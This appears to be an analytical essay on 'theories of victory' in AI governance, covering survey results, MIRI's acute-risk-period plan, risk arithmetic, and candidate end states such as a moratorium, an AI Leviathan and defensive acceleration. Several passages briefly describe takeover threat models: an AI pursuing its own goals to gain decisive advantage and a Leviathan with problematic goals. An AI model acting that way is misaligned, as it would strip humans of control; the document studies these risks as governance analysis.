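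The field was also so new that an "expert" could have only modest experience. Aird guessed that the median age of people in the field was about 26. He led a team that he thought made up around a tenth of the field, and a little over three years earlier he had been teaching high-school mathematics. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about 25%, but told Hear This Idea that he had not thought much about the number and had mostly deferred to other people. If many respondents did the same, their answers partly repeated a few influential opinions, and agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among 107 independent judgements.

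Agreement also does not show that a plan would work. Respondents might all favour an international regime because each assumed that somebody else knew how to bring China into it. The question could also have led respondents to come up with theories they did not already have, since people asked for a high-level plan will usually write one down, even if they have never based a decision on it.

One critic argued in a later online discussion that a survey was the wrong way to find valuable goals. The critic wanted researchers to reason backwards from an end such as surviving AI, look for the main barriers and have others criticise the results. Surveys could still help a community learn what its members believed. This distinction seems fair. The theory-of-victory question combined a little of both approaches, since respondents were asked to reason about the whole route before rating parts of it,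 but the survey had no stage for testing the routes.

The answers also became dated quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, just as the survey was finishing, and politicians soon took much more interest in AI. A member of the team at Rethink Priorities later regretted the timing and warned that readers might notice "odd omissions", because new policy opportunities had opened since. The team member still considered the results a good overview for people who already knew the basics, and was pleased that two training programmes had put them on their reading lists. A new edition was possible in a year or two.

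### Funders' later use of the phrase

Open Philanthropy granted Rethink Priorities a further $2,728,319 over two years to expand its AI governance work. In April 2023 Muehlhauser published *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, which links to MichaelA and MaxRa, though the link does not show that the survey changed any decision.

There is no good evidence that a funder later made the phrase part of its grantmaking. The public descriptions of the two Rethink Priorities grants do not use it or name an end state that the research was supposed to help bring about. The descriptions are very short, however, and grant officers may have discussed theories of victory with applicants or among themselves. The clearest public links between the phrase and a funder are Muehlhauser's comment and the survey his foundation commissioned. Neither is a requirement that applicants explain how their work would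 help end the danger.

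## What counted as victory: avoiding catastrophe, ending the acute risk period, or existential security

Writers who used "theory of victory" for AI risk had at least three end states in mind. Some wanted only to avoid a catastrophe. Others wanted to end the acute risk period, when nothing reliably stops someone from building a catastrophic system. The most demanding was existential security, in which the risk becomes negligible and stays that way. A plan can reach one of these end states and miss the others, so two people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about whether a plan would achieve victory.

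### Avoiding catastrophe

The least demanding definition appeared in *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that set out the arguments about whether people worried about AGI should work on EU policy. One of them was the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because it is easier than making a separate product for Europe.

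A commenter, Richard, said he was working backwards from a theory of victory. He thought realism described the politics of catastrophic AGI much better than liberalism did. In international relations, realists expect states to compete for power and distrust one another, while liberals think trade and shared institutions can make cooperation last. Another reader, tamgent, objected that Richard was working backwards from a theory of catastrophe. He had predicted how states would behave by default, which does not show how they would have to behave for things to go well. People who wanted a good outcome might try to make states more cooperative, while still taking the pressures on them seriously.

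The post's author then explained that "victory" here meant "avoiding catastrophic AGI", which could require more cooperation between countries. The author treated the two schools as descriptions of low and high trust. Low trust would weaken the Brussels effect and could stop governments from agreeing on a joint way to test whether AI systems are aligned. The author could think of nothing that only mistrust makes possible, but added that building trust might still be a poor use of money.

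The explanation helped because cooperation could now be part of the plan even if it was unlikely by default. But "avoiding catastrophic AGI" only specifies what must not happen. It has no time period, so any year without a catastrophe is a success so far. It also doesn't specify whether a disaster that kills millions counts as catastrophic if the survivors eventually recover.

### Ending the acute risk period

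The earliest use of "acute risk period" found is in a fundraising appeal from December 2017. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, does research on how to align AI that is smarter than humans. MIRI (2017) described its method as choosing a desired outcome, asking for the likeliest way it could come about, and repeating the question until it reached something people could do today. The appeal does not use the phrase "theory of victory", but it reasons in the same direction, from the goal back to the present:

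1. Humanity works out the best long-run future it can, taking all sentient beings into account, and brings it about.
2. To avoid deciding in haste, it first needs a stable period in which to gain knowledge and better judgement.
3. Before that, the acute risk period has to end, because irreversible decisions made under severe time pressure would probably be catastrophic.
4. Ending it requires some technology that reduces the risk.
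5. The likeliest way to get this technology soon enough is to have AGI systems carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks.
6. Developers should give these systems only the capabilities that the tasks need, since every extra capability makes alignment harder.
7. This takes a trustworthy, security-minded project with a large enough lead to spend time on safety, and developers who understand what each part of their system is doing.
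8. Leading researchers therefore have to steer early on towards kinds of AGI that are easy to understand and align.

MIRI aimed its own research at the last step. At least two readers took the whole list for the institute's plan and thought MIRI intended to build AGI itself. MIRI had meant the list as the most plausible explanation of a good outcome, if there was one. It considered other routes less likely but still worth some of the world's effort. Some readers also misread "minimal aligned AGI" in step six as permission to do the least possible alignment work, so MIRI added a note that developers should make alignment their top priority and also minimize the system's capabilities.

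The end of the acute risk period is third from the top of the list, and MIRI did not consider it the final goal. MIRI thought people could say little with confidence about what a good long-term future would look like, and that anyone who rushed to lock one in would probably get it wrong. Ending the immediate danger is a more practical target because people can agree on it while still disagreeing about everything that should follow. Steps four to six closely resemble the single-company theory that Aird later listed.

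By 2024 MIRI still wanted to end the acute risk period, but it had largely changed its plan for doing so. In 2017 it had planned for an aligned AGI to end the danger, and now it hoped governments would hold AGI back. MIRI wrote in its 2024 strategy update that the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss extinction risk. It now thought it more likely that governments would prevent the development of unaligned, smarter-than-human AI, and more possible that humanity would start a "megaproject squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period". In a footnote, MIRI added that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of its leading figures, thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of cognitive ability and should work on enhancing human cognition instead. A reader asked whether promoting international cooperation to buy time was really a better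 use of effort than working directly on mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer).

This end state is clearer than "no catastrophe" because it requires a change in the world. Its weak point is that it leaves the length of the stable period open. MIRI wanted the period to last until the relevant people had "whatever capabilities and knowledge are required". That could take ten years or a thousand, and a safeguard that works for ten years may not work for a thousand.

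### Existential security

Existential security means that existential risk is low and stays low. The term is best known from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord wanted humanity to reach existential security first and then take its time deciding what future to pursue. MIRI had described much the same sequence in 2017.

In its post, Convergence Analysis defined "theory of victory" to include existential security. Under this definition, the risk from AI must be negligible forever, or at least for "long enough" that people can plan the future carefully, and the end state must leave humanity's options open. Existential security makes human flourishing possible but does not include it.

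In the post, Convergence Analysis anticipates an objection from ordinary risk management. Safety engineers and insurers manage risk continually and never expect it to disappear. Convergence Analysis replies that this is not good enough for a disaster that can happen only once, because if the risk remains more than negligible, a catastrophe becomes all but certain given enough time.

The definition covers only risk from AI, so it is narrower than Ord's. Humanity could be secure against AI and still destroy itself with engineered viruses. Convergence Analysis accepts that the best plan for AI may not be the best plan for existential risk as a whole. If two plans reduce AI risk equally, it might prefer the one that gives people the benefits of advanced AI sooner, since these could include protection against nuclear, biological and climate risks.

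A commenter proposed another way to win, in which a few powers have advanced AI and avoid conflict because they get along or because each could destroy the others. Another replied that this peace would not last as AI became more intelligent, since each power would have reason to race ahead, and that it would probably turn into something else after a few years. If so, it would avoid catastrophe for a while but fall well short of existential security.

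### Maas's "complete stories"

In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), Maas described theories of victory as "complete stories" about how humanity successfully gets through the transition to advanced AI, but he did not choose between these end states. The wording is quoted, most likely from *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an overview of the field posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Convergence Analysis also drew on that overview for a definition, along with the survey by Aird and Räuker.

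A year earlier, Maas had accepted a "loose" theory of victory for each of his strategic perspectives, so "complete" is a stricter standard. A story that goes from a treaty to a safe world is complete only if it explains how the treaty stops a secret project. But the definition does not specify when the transition ends. A complete story could end on the day the first transformative system turns out to be harmless, or centuries later, when nobody is able to build a dangerous one. It is unsurprising that the definition allows every end state, because Maas meant his review to record how people used terms, not to decide which use was best.

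### How small a yearly risk has to be

Small yearly risks add up. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is p every year, the chance that one happens within n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of catastrophe is p every year, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% a year, humanity's chance of getting through a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the chance of catastrophe within that century is about 63%.

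Convergence Analysis states its requirement as an "expected time to failure" of several hundred or several thousand years. If the yearly risk p is constant, this is the average wait for a catastrophe, 1/p years. An expected time of 500 years corresponds to a risk of 0.2% a year and a 50% chance of catastrophe within about 346 years.

| Expected time to failure | Risk per year | Catastrophe within 100 years | Catastrophe within 1,000 years |
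|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 500 years | 0.2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 years | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Few people would call an 18% chance of catastrophe in a century negligible, so the lower end of the numerical standard allows far more risk than the definition in words. The second half of the definition, security for "long enough" to plan, doesn't resolve this mismatch. Even if careful planning took only 50 years, a yearly risk of 0.2% would mean about a 9.5% chance of a catastrophe interrupting it.

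In an earlier post on scenario planning, which tests strategies against several possible futures, Convergence Analysis argued that a theory of victory should ideally keep reducing the risk, not just hold it at a low level. Even a low yearly risk eventually adds up to an unacceptable total if it stays constant, whereas the total may approach a limit if the yearly risk keeps falling.

Suppose the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The yearly risks add up to

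0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 + … = 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.10

The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 9.5%, slightly lower than this sum, because it can happen only once. That is less than the risk humanity would face in eleven years at a constant 1% a year.

A commenter agreed that a risk of 1% a year was utterly unacceptable but doubted that the risk had to keep falling. Once it was constant and low enough that the expected time to failure was many millions of years, other projects would probably do more good than reducing it further, since future resources are very probably finite. The commenter expected reaching an acceptably low rate to be nearly all of the difficulty. The post's author conceded that an expected time of millions of years would also be a sustainable victory, but questioned whether reaching a low rate was nearly all of the difficulty, arguing that nuclear risk might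 have been acceptably low after the Soviet Union fell if it had kept falling, but it did not.

The numbers mostly support the commenter. A constant risk of one in a million per year takes about 100,000 years to reach the 9.5% total of the falling risk, so anyone planning for a shorter period should prefer the constant risk. About two-thirds of the falling risk comes in the first ten years, before the decline has had much effect. A plan in which risk starts high and falls steadily could easily be worse than one that quickly reaches a low rate and stays there.

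Falling risk is not enough, either. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a hundredth of its value each year, the chance of an eventual catastrophe is about 63%, the same as for a century at a constant 1%. Catastrophe can even be certain eventually when the risk falls every year. With a risk of 1/100 in the first year, 1/101 in the second and 1/102 in the third, the chance of surviving n years is 99/(99 + n), which shrinks towards zero. The relevant quantity is the sum of the yearly risks over the period one cares about. Only someone who cares about an unlimited future has to insist that the risk approach zero, and do so quickly enough to limit that sum.

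The nuclear example suggests a different reason for wanting risk to keep falling. The formula assumes that planners know p and that p will not rise again, but safeguards wear out and governments leave treaties. A plan that keeps improving its safeguards has some margin for such setbacks, unlike one that relies on a single low rate. Under the wording of the later post on theories of victory, risk can be "maintained (or further reduced)", so a constant rate became acceptable.

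### A ten-year pause under each definition

Whether a pause in AI development counts as victory depends on the chosen end state. Suppose the risk of catastrophe without a pause is 1% a year, and every country stops developing dangerous systems for exactly ten years. Suppose also, generously, that the risk is zero while the pause lasts. Without the pause, the chance of a catastrophe in those ten years would have been about 9.6%. Someone who only wanted to avoid a catastrophe during that decade can call the pause a complete success.

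The other two definitions depend on what the world looks like once the pause is over:

| After the ten years | Risk per year afterwards | Catastrophe within a century of the start | Acute risk period over? | Existential security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies resume as before | 1% | 60% | No | No |
| Inspectors catch most dangerous projects | 0.1% | 8.6% | Arguably | Only by the numerical standard |
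| Safeguards make a catastrophe almost impossible | 0.0001% | 0.01% | Yes | Yes, if the safeguards last |

If companies resume as before, the pause lowers the risk over the century from 63% to 60%. The danger is postponed, but by MIRI's definition the acute risk period continues. The pause is much more useful if people spend the ten years building inspection systems or solving alignment. So a campaigner who wants existential security has to explain what happens during the pause, while one who wants to avoid a catastrophe soon can focus on getting governments to agree to it.

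If people expect a breakthrough in alignment within ten years, a pause that only provides time for it may be the best plan available. But their causal claim then includes the breakthrough, so they should say how likely they think it is. Convergence Analysis avoids the problem of the end date by discussing an indefinite moratorium, which humanity could lift once it had robust safeguards. That would meet the strictest definition for as long as it held, but it is much harder to obtain and enforce than a ten-year agreement.

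### The definition that spread furthest

Existential security is the end state that others most clearly adopted along with the phrase. Notes published by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, repeat the Convergence Analysis definition almost word for word, and add that a theory of victory seems similar to a strategy, though perhaps less action-oriented. A separate comparison of AI governance strategies also describes theories of victory as high-level accounts of end states and broad routes to existential security. This is little evidence, and it may mostly reflect one organisation's influence, since the notes draw directly on the Convergence Analysis post.

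"Acute risk period" has been in use for longer. One writer on AI safety made it part of the field's "core question" of how to build an AI system that helps end the period ethically without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. Aird used the idea for one of his five theories of victory. In its appeal, however, MIRI called its own account a "mainline" success scenario, so people could adopt the idea without the military phrase. Only the forum exchange about the EU explicitly defined victory as "avoiding catastrophic AGI", although many people who never defined the word may have meant something similar.

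Later writers also used "victory" without adopting an existing definition. Douglas (2025), in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, proposed using AI to improve how societies reason, coordinate and steer their institutions. He thought almost nobody wants the world to end, so if humanity destroys itself, it will be because it was not good enough at these things. Victory would be a civilisation coherent enough not to destroy itself while "keeping anchored to what's good". Beyond some threshold, which might be high, such a civilisation could largely eliminate the dangers it creates for itself. This is close to existential security, but it would come from better collective decisions and would not require an aligned superintelligence.

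## The 2024 argument that AI governance needs a theory of victory

Convergence Analysis, with a staff of nine, made the most developed case for theories of victory in two forum posts in 2024. In February, it argued that planners should test strategies against many possible futures because nobody can reliably forecast AI, and it treated theories of victory as one way to judge how a strategy performs in each future. According to its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, this work led directly to the June post, *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory*, which asked everyone in the field to decide what winning would look like and, where appropriate, to say so in public.

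### Planning without reliable forecasts

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (Katzke, 2024) began with the poor record of AI predictions. In a large survey, AI experts disagreed so widely that most of them had to be wrong, and their answers changed with the wording of the question. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, how often similar events have happened before, but nobody can work one out for surviving the arrival of transformative AI.

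One analysis of a 2019 tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting site, found that its AI predictions only narrowly beat chance. A study of other AI questions on the site found more favorable results. Forecasts on the yes-or-no questions had a Brier score of 0.207. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so the Metaculus score was about 17% lower than the score from always answering 50%.

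The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a months-long tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, debated existential risks. The experts began with much higher estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, and the two groups never converged. A commenter on *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* pointed to an account by one of the superforecasters, who had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning and suspected that people who knew little about the subject had been guiding others who knew just as little. If that is right, the tournament is weaker evidence that AI is unpredictable than Katzke took it to be.

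His alternative was scenario planning. Planners build possible futures from strategic parameters, a term he took from Maas for the uncertain features of the world that determine which strategies would work, such as when transformative AI arrives, how quickly it improves and how hard it is to align. Each scenario gives every parameter a value. One actor may be able to change a parameter that another has to accept. For example, a large government can help write the international safety standards that a small company has to live with.

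Three possible arrival times for AGI and three levels of difficulty for alignment make nine scenarios. Katzke used this grid to show why planners should look at parameters together. If alignment is easy, AGI in five years might be better than AGI in 20, because people would get the benefits sooner. To a planner who looked only at arrival time, 20 years might seem better, because people would have longer to prepare.

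The difficulty is that scenarios multiply. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether EU competition law would still work as AI developed, used four parameters with three values and one with six:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 scenarios

They examined the parameters mostly one at a time, which made the work manageable but left out combinations of them. Kilian and colleagues used 14 parameters with a total of 47 values, which gave 15,116,544 scenarios, too many to examine individually. They instead asked experts for forecasts and used a computer to find four groups of values that tended to go together.

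Katzke objected that these four scenarios could predict the future only as well as the experts could. A commenter argued that experts who disagree about when AGI will arrive may still agree on what would follow from an early or late arrival, and that a scenario built on that agreement could be more accurate than their predicted dates. The reply was that 14 parameters form 91 pairs, and it was unclear whether experts would agree about enough of them.

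Clarke and colleagues instead drew a diagram of how 26 parameters affect one another and the probability of catastrophe, so that a planner can represent a strategy as a change to one parameter and follow its effects. Katzke liked this directness but thought the method fragile, because a simple causal diagram is unlikely to capture something so complex and unprecedented. He thought people could reason through scenarios by hand with at most about four to six parameters. Even that limit is generous, because if each parameter has three possible values, four parameters produce 81 scenarios and six produce 729.

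### Threat models and theories of victory

Planners also need some way to tell whether a strategy has worked in a given scenario. Katzke offered two. A threat model describes a catastrophe and the events leading directly to it, and a theory of victory describes how people avert one. He sorted threat models into four kinds:

- Intentional: someone uses AI to release an engineered pandemic or to lock in a dictatorship.
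- Structural: competition pushes companies or countries to deploy systems they know to be dangerous.
- Accidental: complex systems interact in ways nobody foresaw, as when automated trading contributed to a trillion-dollar stock market crash in 2010.
- Agential: an AI system pursues goals of its own and gains a decisive advantage over humanity.

Disasters of these kinds that are not existential can still affect existential risk. AI-generated misinformation could weaken a society's ability to deal with other threats, while a serious accident might frighten governments into acting.

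Katzke found much less published work on theories of victory than on threat models. He summarised the six stories by Hobbhahn and colleagues and the five theories that Aird had listed in his interview, which Katzke credited to the survey by Räuker and Aird. He described easy alignment as more of a hope than a plan, and pointed out that it would deal only with agential threats. People could still use a perfectly obedient system to build a weapon. Some of the matches he made between the two lists are debatable. For example, he paired the international monitoring regime with the story about many safeguards, although US–Chinese cooperation seems a closer match.

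He proposed that a theory of victory should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable, meaning that the yearly risk should keep falling. Because a sustainable plan might be hard to carry out quickly, he allowed for two stages, with people first pursuing something more achievable to gain time.

### One goal instead of many dangers

In its June post, Convergence Analysis argued that the goal of AI governance as a whole should be existential security, which people had mostly pursued by trying to block one threat after another. It thought planning for one outcome was generally easier than avoiding several. It also suspected that different groups were pursuing incompatible ends, perhaps without realising it, and that a measure against one threat could undermine the work on another. If so, people in the field should describe the end state they want and how they expect to reach it.

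Convergence Analysis supported the claim about one outcome with an analogy to chess. New players keep falling into opening traps. They could learn to avoid each trap, but many find it easier to learn an opening system such as the London, in which White puts the pieces on much the same squares almost regardless of what Black does. Convergence Analysis suggested that a theory of victory could likewise spare planners from dealing with each threat separately.

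The chess analogy is weaker than it looks because nobody has tested an end state for AI the way players have tested the London System. Beginners can trust that opening because stronger players have tried it in a huge number of games and know which traps it avoids. AI planners have to go through the threats themselves to find out whether an end state is safe. And since existential security requires every AI threat to be negligible, treating it as one goal does not reduce the number of things that have to go right. A single goal saves effort only if one measure deals with several threats at once, as a working ban on superintelligence might deal with misuse, racing and loss of control.

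Players of the London also learn to make the same moves whatever the opponent does, whereas the post recommends different plans for different scenarios. And the London is only an opening, so a player who gets every piece to the right square still has to win the game. The quotation at the top of the post fits the argument better. In it, the former world champion José Raúl Capablanca advises players to study the endgame first, because the earlier stages make sense only in relation to it.

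Convergence Analysis gave no examples of groups working toward incompatible ends, but such conflicts are easy to construct. Moving all advanced AI work into one guarded government laboratory would make it harder for terrorists to steal the technology, but would also give it to whoever controlled the government. People who considered only terrorism could support the laboratory without noticing that it would make a dictatorship easier. Stating the end state they wanted would expose the conflict, though it would not resolve it.

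### The criteria

Convergence Analysis divided a theory of victory into an endgame and a strategy, and set conditions for each.

The endgame has to be existentially secure and keep humanity's options open. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could be very safe from AI and still fail this test, as could a mediocre future that nobody could change. The post drew on the AI researcher Katja Grace, who has pointed out that the first future people arrive at need not be the best one, even if AI poses no existential risk. Humanity might want a "long reflection", a period for working out what relationship with AI it wants.

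The strategy has to be plausible and prescribe action. Persuading every major AI company to stop voluntarily and immediately is implausible, and hoping that an unforeseen technical barrier will halt AI progress prescribes no action. By that standard, two of the stories in *What success looks like*, easy alignment and alignment by chance, are mostly descriptions of good luck rather than strategies.

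Finally, the whole theory has to be robust, meaning that it meets the other conditions in every plausible scenario. This part of the argument draws on the February post. Convergence Analysis recognised that one endgame and one strategy would probably not be enough, so it allowed a theory to consist of conditional plans, such as pursuing endgame A with strategy X in one scenario and endgame B with strategy Y in another.

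### Russell, Einstein and the bomb

Convergence Analysis used the early years of nuclear weapons as a precedent. There was little hope of preventing the first bomb during a world war. Otto Frisch, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, recalled the fear that German scientists had had the same idea. But only the United States could build nuclear weapons until 1949, and Convergence Analysis dates the existential danger to later, when both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and large arsenals. Governments may have had several years in which they could have stopped the build-up.

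Several scientists wanted them to agree to do so. Niels Bohr interested President Roosevelt in an approach to the Soviet Union, but Roosevelt deferred to Churchill, whose meeting with Bohr went badly. Albert Einstein argued for a world government. He thought both a preventive war and a world of nuclear-armed states would end in the collapse of civilisation. He also thought an offer of federation might eventually win over the Soviet bloc and would do no harm if it failed. Even Edward Teller, later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, supported world government for a time.

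Bertrand Russell wanted a similar end state but proposed a very different way to reach it. In *The Bomb and Civilization*, written shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he called for an international authority that would control all uranium, have the sole power to make atomic bombs and command enough armed force to protect them. The United States would use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament everywhere except in countries that joined it in a close military alliance. Russell thought this might take "one or two wars", which would be brief and end in American victory.

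Einstein thought a preventive war would be nothing like that. No military leader had suggested that the Soviet Union would surrender without a ground invasion of Europe and Asia. He thought even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins, and the winners would have to police the Soviet Union for generations. Russell's end state was clear, but his causal claim depended on a guess about how the enemy would respond to bombing. Heim and colleagues found the same weakness in military cost imposition.

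Nobody carried out either of the 1945 plans, so we don't know whether they would have worked. Instead, the world settled into mutually assured destruction, in which each side deters an attack by threatening to destroy the other in return. Convergence Analysis acknowledged that no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but did not count this as existential security because deterrence works only while leaders behave rationally enough.

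The comparison with AI rests mainly on one similarity. Both technologies could give their owner a decisive strategic advantage, so countries have a reason to race. In other respects they differ, and the differences do not all make AI harder to govern:

| Difference | Effect on an agreement not to build |
|---|---|
| Developers could lose control of an AI system, while a bomb stays under control | Easier: a country may decide that winning the race is not in its interest |
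| AI can do almost anything, while a bomb has one use | Harder: countries give up medical and economic benefits |
| People can copy a trained model, while each bomb needs rare materials and a large industry | Harder: one theft can spread the technology |
| AI can strengthen defences, while a nuclear weapon can only deter another | Uncertain: countries may trust their defences and not want an agreement |

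Katzke later took the possibility of losing control much further in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argued that the usual reasons for an American race to superintelligence are also reasons against it. If superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then rivals have grounds to start a war before the race is over. The race would also raise the risk of losing control of the system and of undermining liberal democracy. Russell's plan carried no comparable risk that the weapon would act against the side that built it.

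Other researchers doubt that nuclear precedents are much use. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly and largely favors new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

### A moratorium

The first candidate in the June post is an international moratorium, in which countries indefinitely prevent AI development beyond some threshold. Convergence Analysis quoted the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who argues that humanity can get nearly all the benefits it wants from less powerful systems and can always build more powerful ones later. It also quoted Yudkowsky's demands in *Time*: no exceptions for governments or armies, a limit on the computing power used to train any AI system, and a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

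An indefinite moratorium that people can later lift is a good end state for security and for keeping options open. Its plausibility is in doubt because every capable country would have to hold back from a technology that promises military advantage and great wealth, and international institutions would need effective control over computing power.

Convergence Analysis considered the historical record mixed. Since the Cold War, countries have been fairly successful at stopping the spread of nuclear weapons but less successful at giving them up. They long failed to restrain the use of fossil fuels, which, like computing power, are useful but dangerous without limits. Some successes may not carry over to AI, because an AI catastrophe might come without similar warning. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned public opinion against nuclear weapons without threatening humanity's survival,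 and climate change has been slow enough for experts to agree and for engineers to develop renewable energy.

Yudkowsky wanted the limit on computing power to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. If efficiency doubled every year, a limit of 10,000 chips would have to fall to about ten within a decade to hold capability constant. A commenter on another forum extended this reasoning, arguing that a permanent moratorium would eventually have to cover personal computers and smartphones, although its supporters usually discuss only data centres. Because controlling data centres alone might be enough for 10 or 20 years, the commenter favoured an openly temporary moratorium, with heavy spending on alignment in the meantime. Another reader replied that personal computers would matter only if algorithms could keep improving that far.

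The post still judged the moratorium plausible and prescriptive, and the proposal has since become more concrete. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI, drafts an agreement that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. The halt would last until development could proceed without the risks, so the agreement also keeps options open. The added detail gives governments more to act on but does not make them more willing to sign.

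### An AI Leviathan

The second candidate, an AI Leviathan, is a transformative AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that prevents anyone else from building another. It is named after the all-powerful sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy. The first country or company to develop transformative AI could impose a Leviathan on the rest, as Russell wanted the United States to do with the bomb, or several powers could create one together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a version in which rival states set up a superintelligent agency to enforce their treaties.

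The Leviathan could solve the moratorium's enforcement problem, but it might pursue goals of its own. Convergence Analysis proposed that it is not worth building if the first transformative system is more likely to have problematic goals than a moratorium is to succeed without the Leviathan.

This rule compares the chance that the system has problematic goals with the chance that an ordinary moratorium succeeds, when it should use the chance that the moratorium fails. Suppose there is a 30% chance of problematic goals, and the moratorium has a 20% chance of succeeding and an 80% chance of failing. The rule rejects the Leviathan because 30% is more than 20%. But if problematic goals are the only way the Leviathan can fail, it has a 70% chance of success, compared with 20% for the moratorium. Even the corrected comparison treats every failure as equally bad, although people might recover from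 a failed moratorium and could hardly recover from a hostile Leviathan.

The Leviathan does worst on keeping options open. If its builders make a mistake, nobody may be able to correct it. The economist Samuel Hammond has argued for a "bounded" Leviathan that stays under human control, but then malicious or foolish people could exploit that control and weaken the enforcement. Convergence Analysis called the plan prescriptive because it tells one actor to build a well-controlled system and use it, but also clearly underspecified because it leaves open who should build the Leviathan, when they should give it power and how it would represent humanity's interests. These gaps are so large that the plan barely counts as prescriptive.

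*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, considered a future in which one country takes control of AI development worldwide. It judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in that future and in every other it described, except one in which countries build the ability to halt dangerous AI work.

### Defensive acceleration

In defensive acceleration, governments and developers speed up technologies that protect people and slow down those that help attackers. The term comes from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and the idea builds on Bostrom's work on influencing the order in which technologies arrive. Advanced AI would improve cybersecurity, safety research and protection against disease until defence was permanently ahead of attack.

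If this worked, the result would be secure and would keep options open, because people would postpone dangerous technologies only until the right defences existed. Convergence Analysis was less sure it could work, because private companies lead AI development and have little profit incentive to choose defensive products. Governments could pay for defensive research and ban offensive technologies, but a global ban would run into the same problems as the moratorium.

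It is also hard to tell in advance which technologies favour defence. Research on how a virus escapes immunity may help one laboratory design a vaccine and another design a more dangerous virus. The post concluded that defensive acceleration was plausible but difficult, and might work better alongside a moratorium than alone.

The commenter who favoured a temporary moratorium saw a Leviathan as the only workable long-term plan. The commenter argued that existing technology favours attackers and that much of the work on defensive acceleration makes a Leviathan harder to achieve, so others should abandon that work unless the balance shifts. Convergence Analysis had suspected this kind of conflict over ends, and it came to light because the post had named the candidate theories of victory.

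None of the three is clearly robust on its own. A moratorium works only if governments have enough time to negotiate before someone builds a dangerous system. A Leviathan works only if people have already solved the problem of control, as Convergence Analysis noted. Defensive acceleration probably needs AI to improve slowly enough for defences to keep up. The post did not work through the scenarios for each candidate, although the February post had developed the method for doing so.

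### Readers' objections

One commenter rejected the whole approach, arguing that military theories of victory come from studying what failed in earlier wars, and that AI has no failed campaigns to study. Convergence Analysis did not answer this point directly. The commenter fairly described how planners test such theories, but the same reasoning would also rule out much of nuclear strategy, since Gray demanded a theory of victory for a kind of war that had never happened. The lack of earlier cases is a reason to treat any theory of victory for AI as tentative, and perhaps to prefer plans that people can reverse.

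The same commenter asked how the United States could have kept a nuclear monopoly when Soviet spies were stealing secrets from Los Alamos. The reply was that the Soviet Union still needed several years to build a bomb, and that Russell's plan relied on coercion, not secrecy. The commenter answered that espionage had also driven much of China's technological progress, and that no computer network can withstand an attacker with enough time and resources. Convergence Analysis responded that the first country with transformative AI could use it to protect its own networks and stop others from catching up, but said it was not necessarily endorsing the plan.

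A transformative system might well defeat spies who had nothing comparable, but thieves could copy the model before it was running the defences, either during training or just afterwards. The leader would then face a rival with the same capabilities. The Soviet Union had to build an industry around the secrets it stole, whereas someone who steals a model mainly needs enough computers to run it. A monopoly on AI would therefore depend on secrecy in a way that Russell's did not.

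The reader who suggested a balance among a few powers had conceded that it might not be robust enough to include. Convergence Analysis had already excluded nuclear deterrence for a similar reason. However, a footnote to the post suggests that countries with transformative AI might behave rationally enough for deterrence to be reliable. This is speculative, and even reliable deterrence would not help against accidents or loss of control.

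A third reader thought superintelligence was bound to override humans and proposed a "theory of failure", a plan for adapting to that. On the other forum, a commenter offered human extinction as a theory of victory. The commenter did not support it but noted that a few AI researchers regard machines as humanity's rightful successors. Someone replied that only people with inverted values would consider this a victory, and that extinction should not count as one any more than worldwide totalitarianism should.

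The post's definitions exclude extinction, because an extinct humanity cannot plan its future, but less extreme cases are harder to judge. Convergence Analysis ruled out "obviously undesirable" futures, and people disagree about which those are. Two people who accept the criteria could still disagree about whether a Leviathan that watched every computer on Earth would be a dystopia or a reasonable trade for survival.

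### Whether a set of if-then plans is one theory

In a footnote, Convergence Analysis said that its set of conditional plans could also be called a portfolio of theories of victory, and that the distinction was not important. Military planners do make this distinction. Heim and colleagues compared several theories for one war over Taiwan and recommended denial. NSI's *U.S. Military Theories of Victory* (2024), a summary of a talk by Heim and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, gives their definition of the term as a causal explanation of why one's side will win. A list of such explanations, each for a different future, does not yet explain why anyone will win in the future that occurs.

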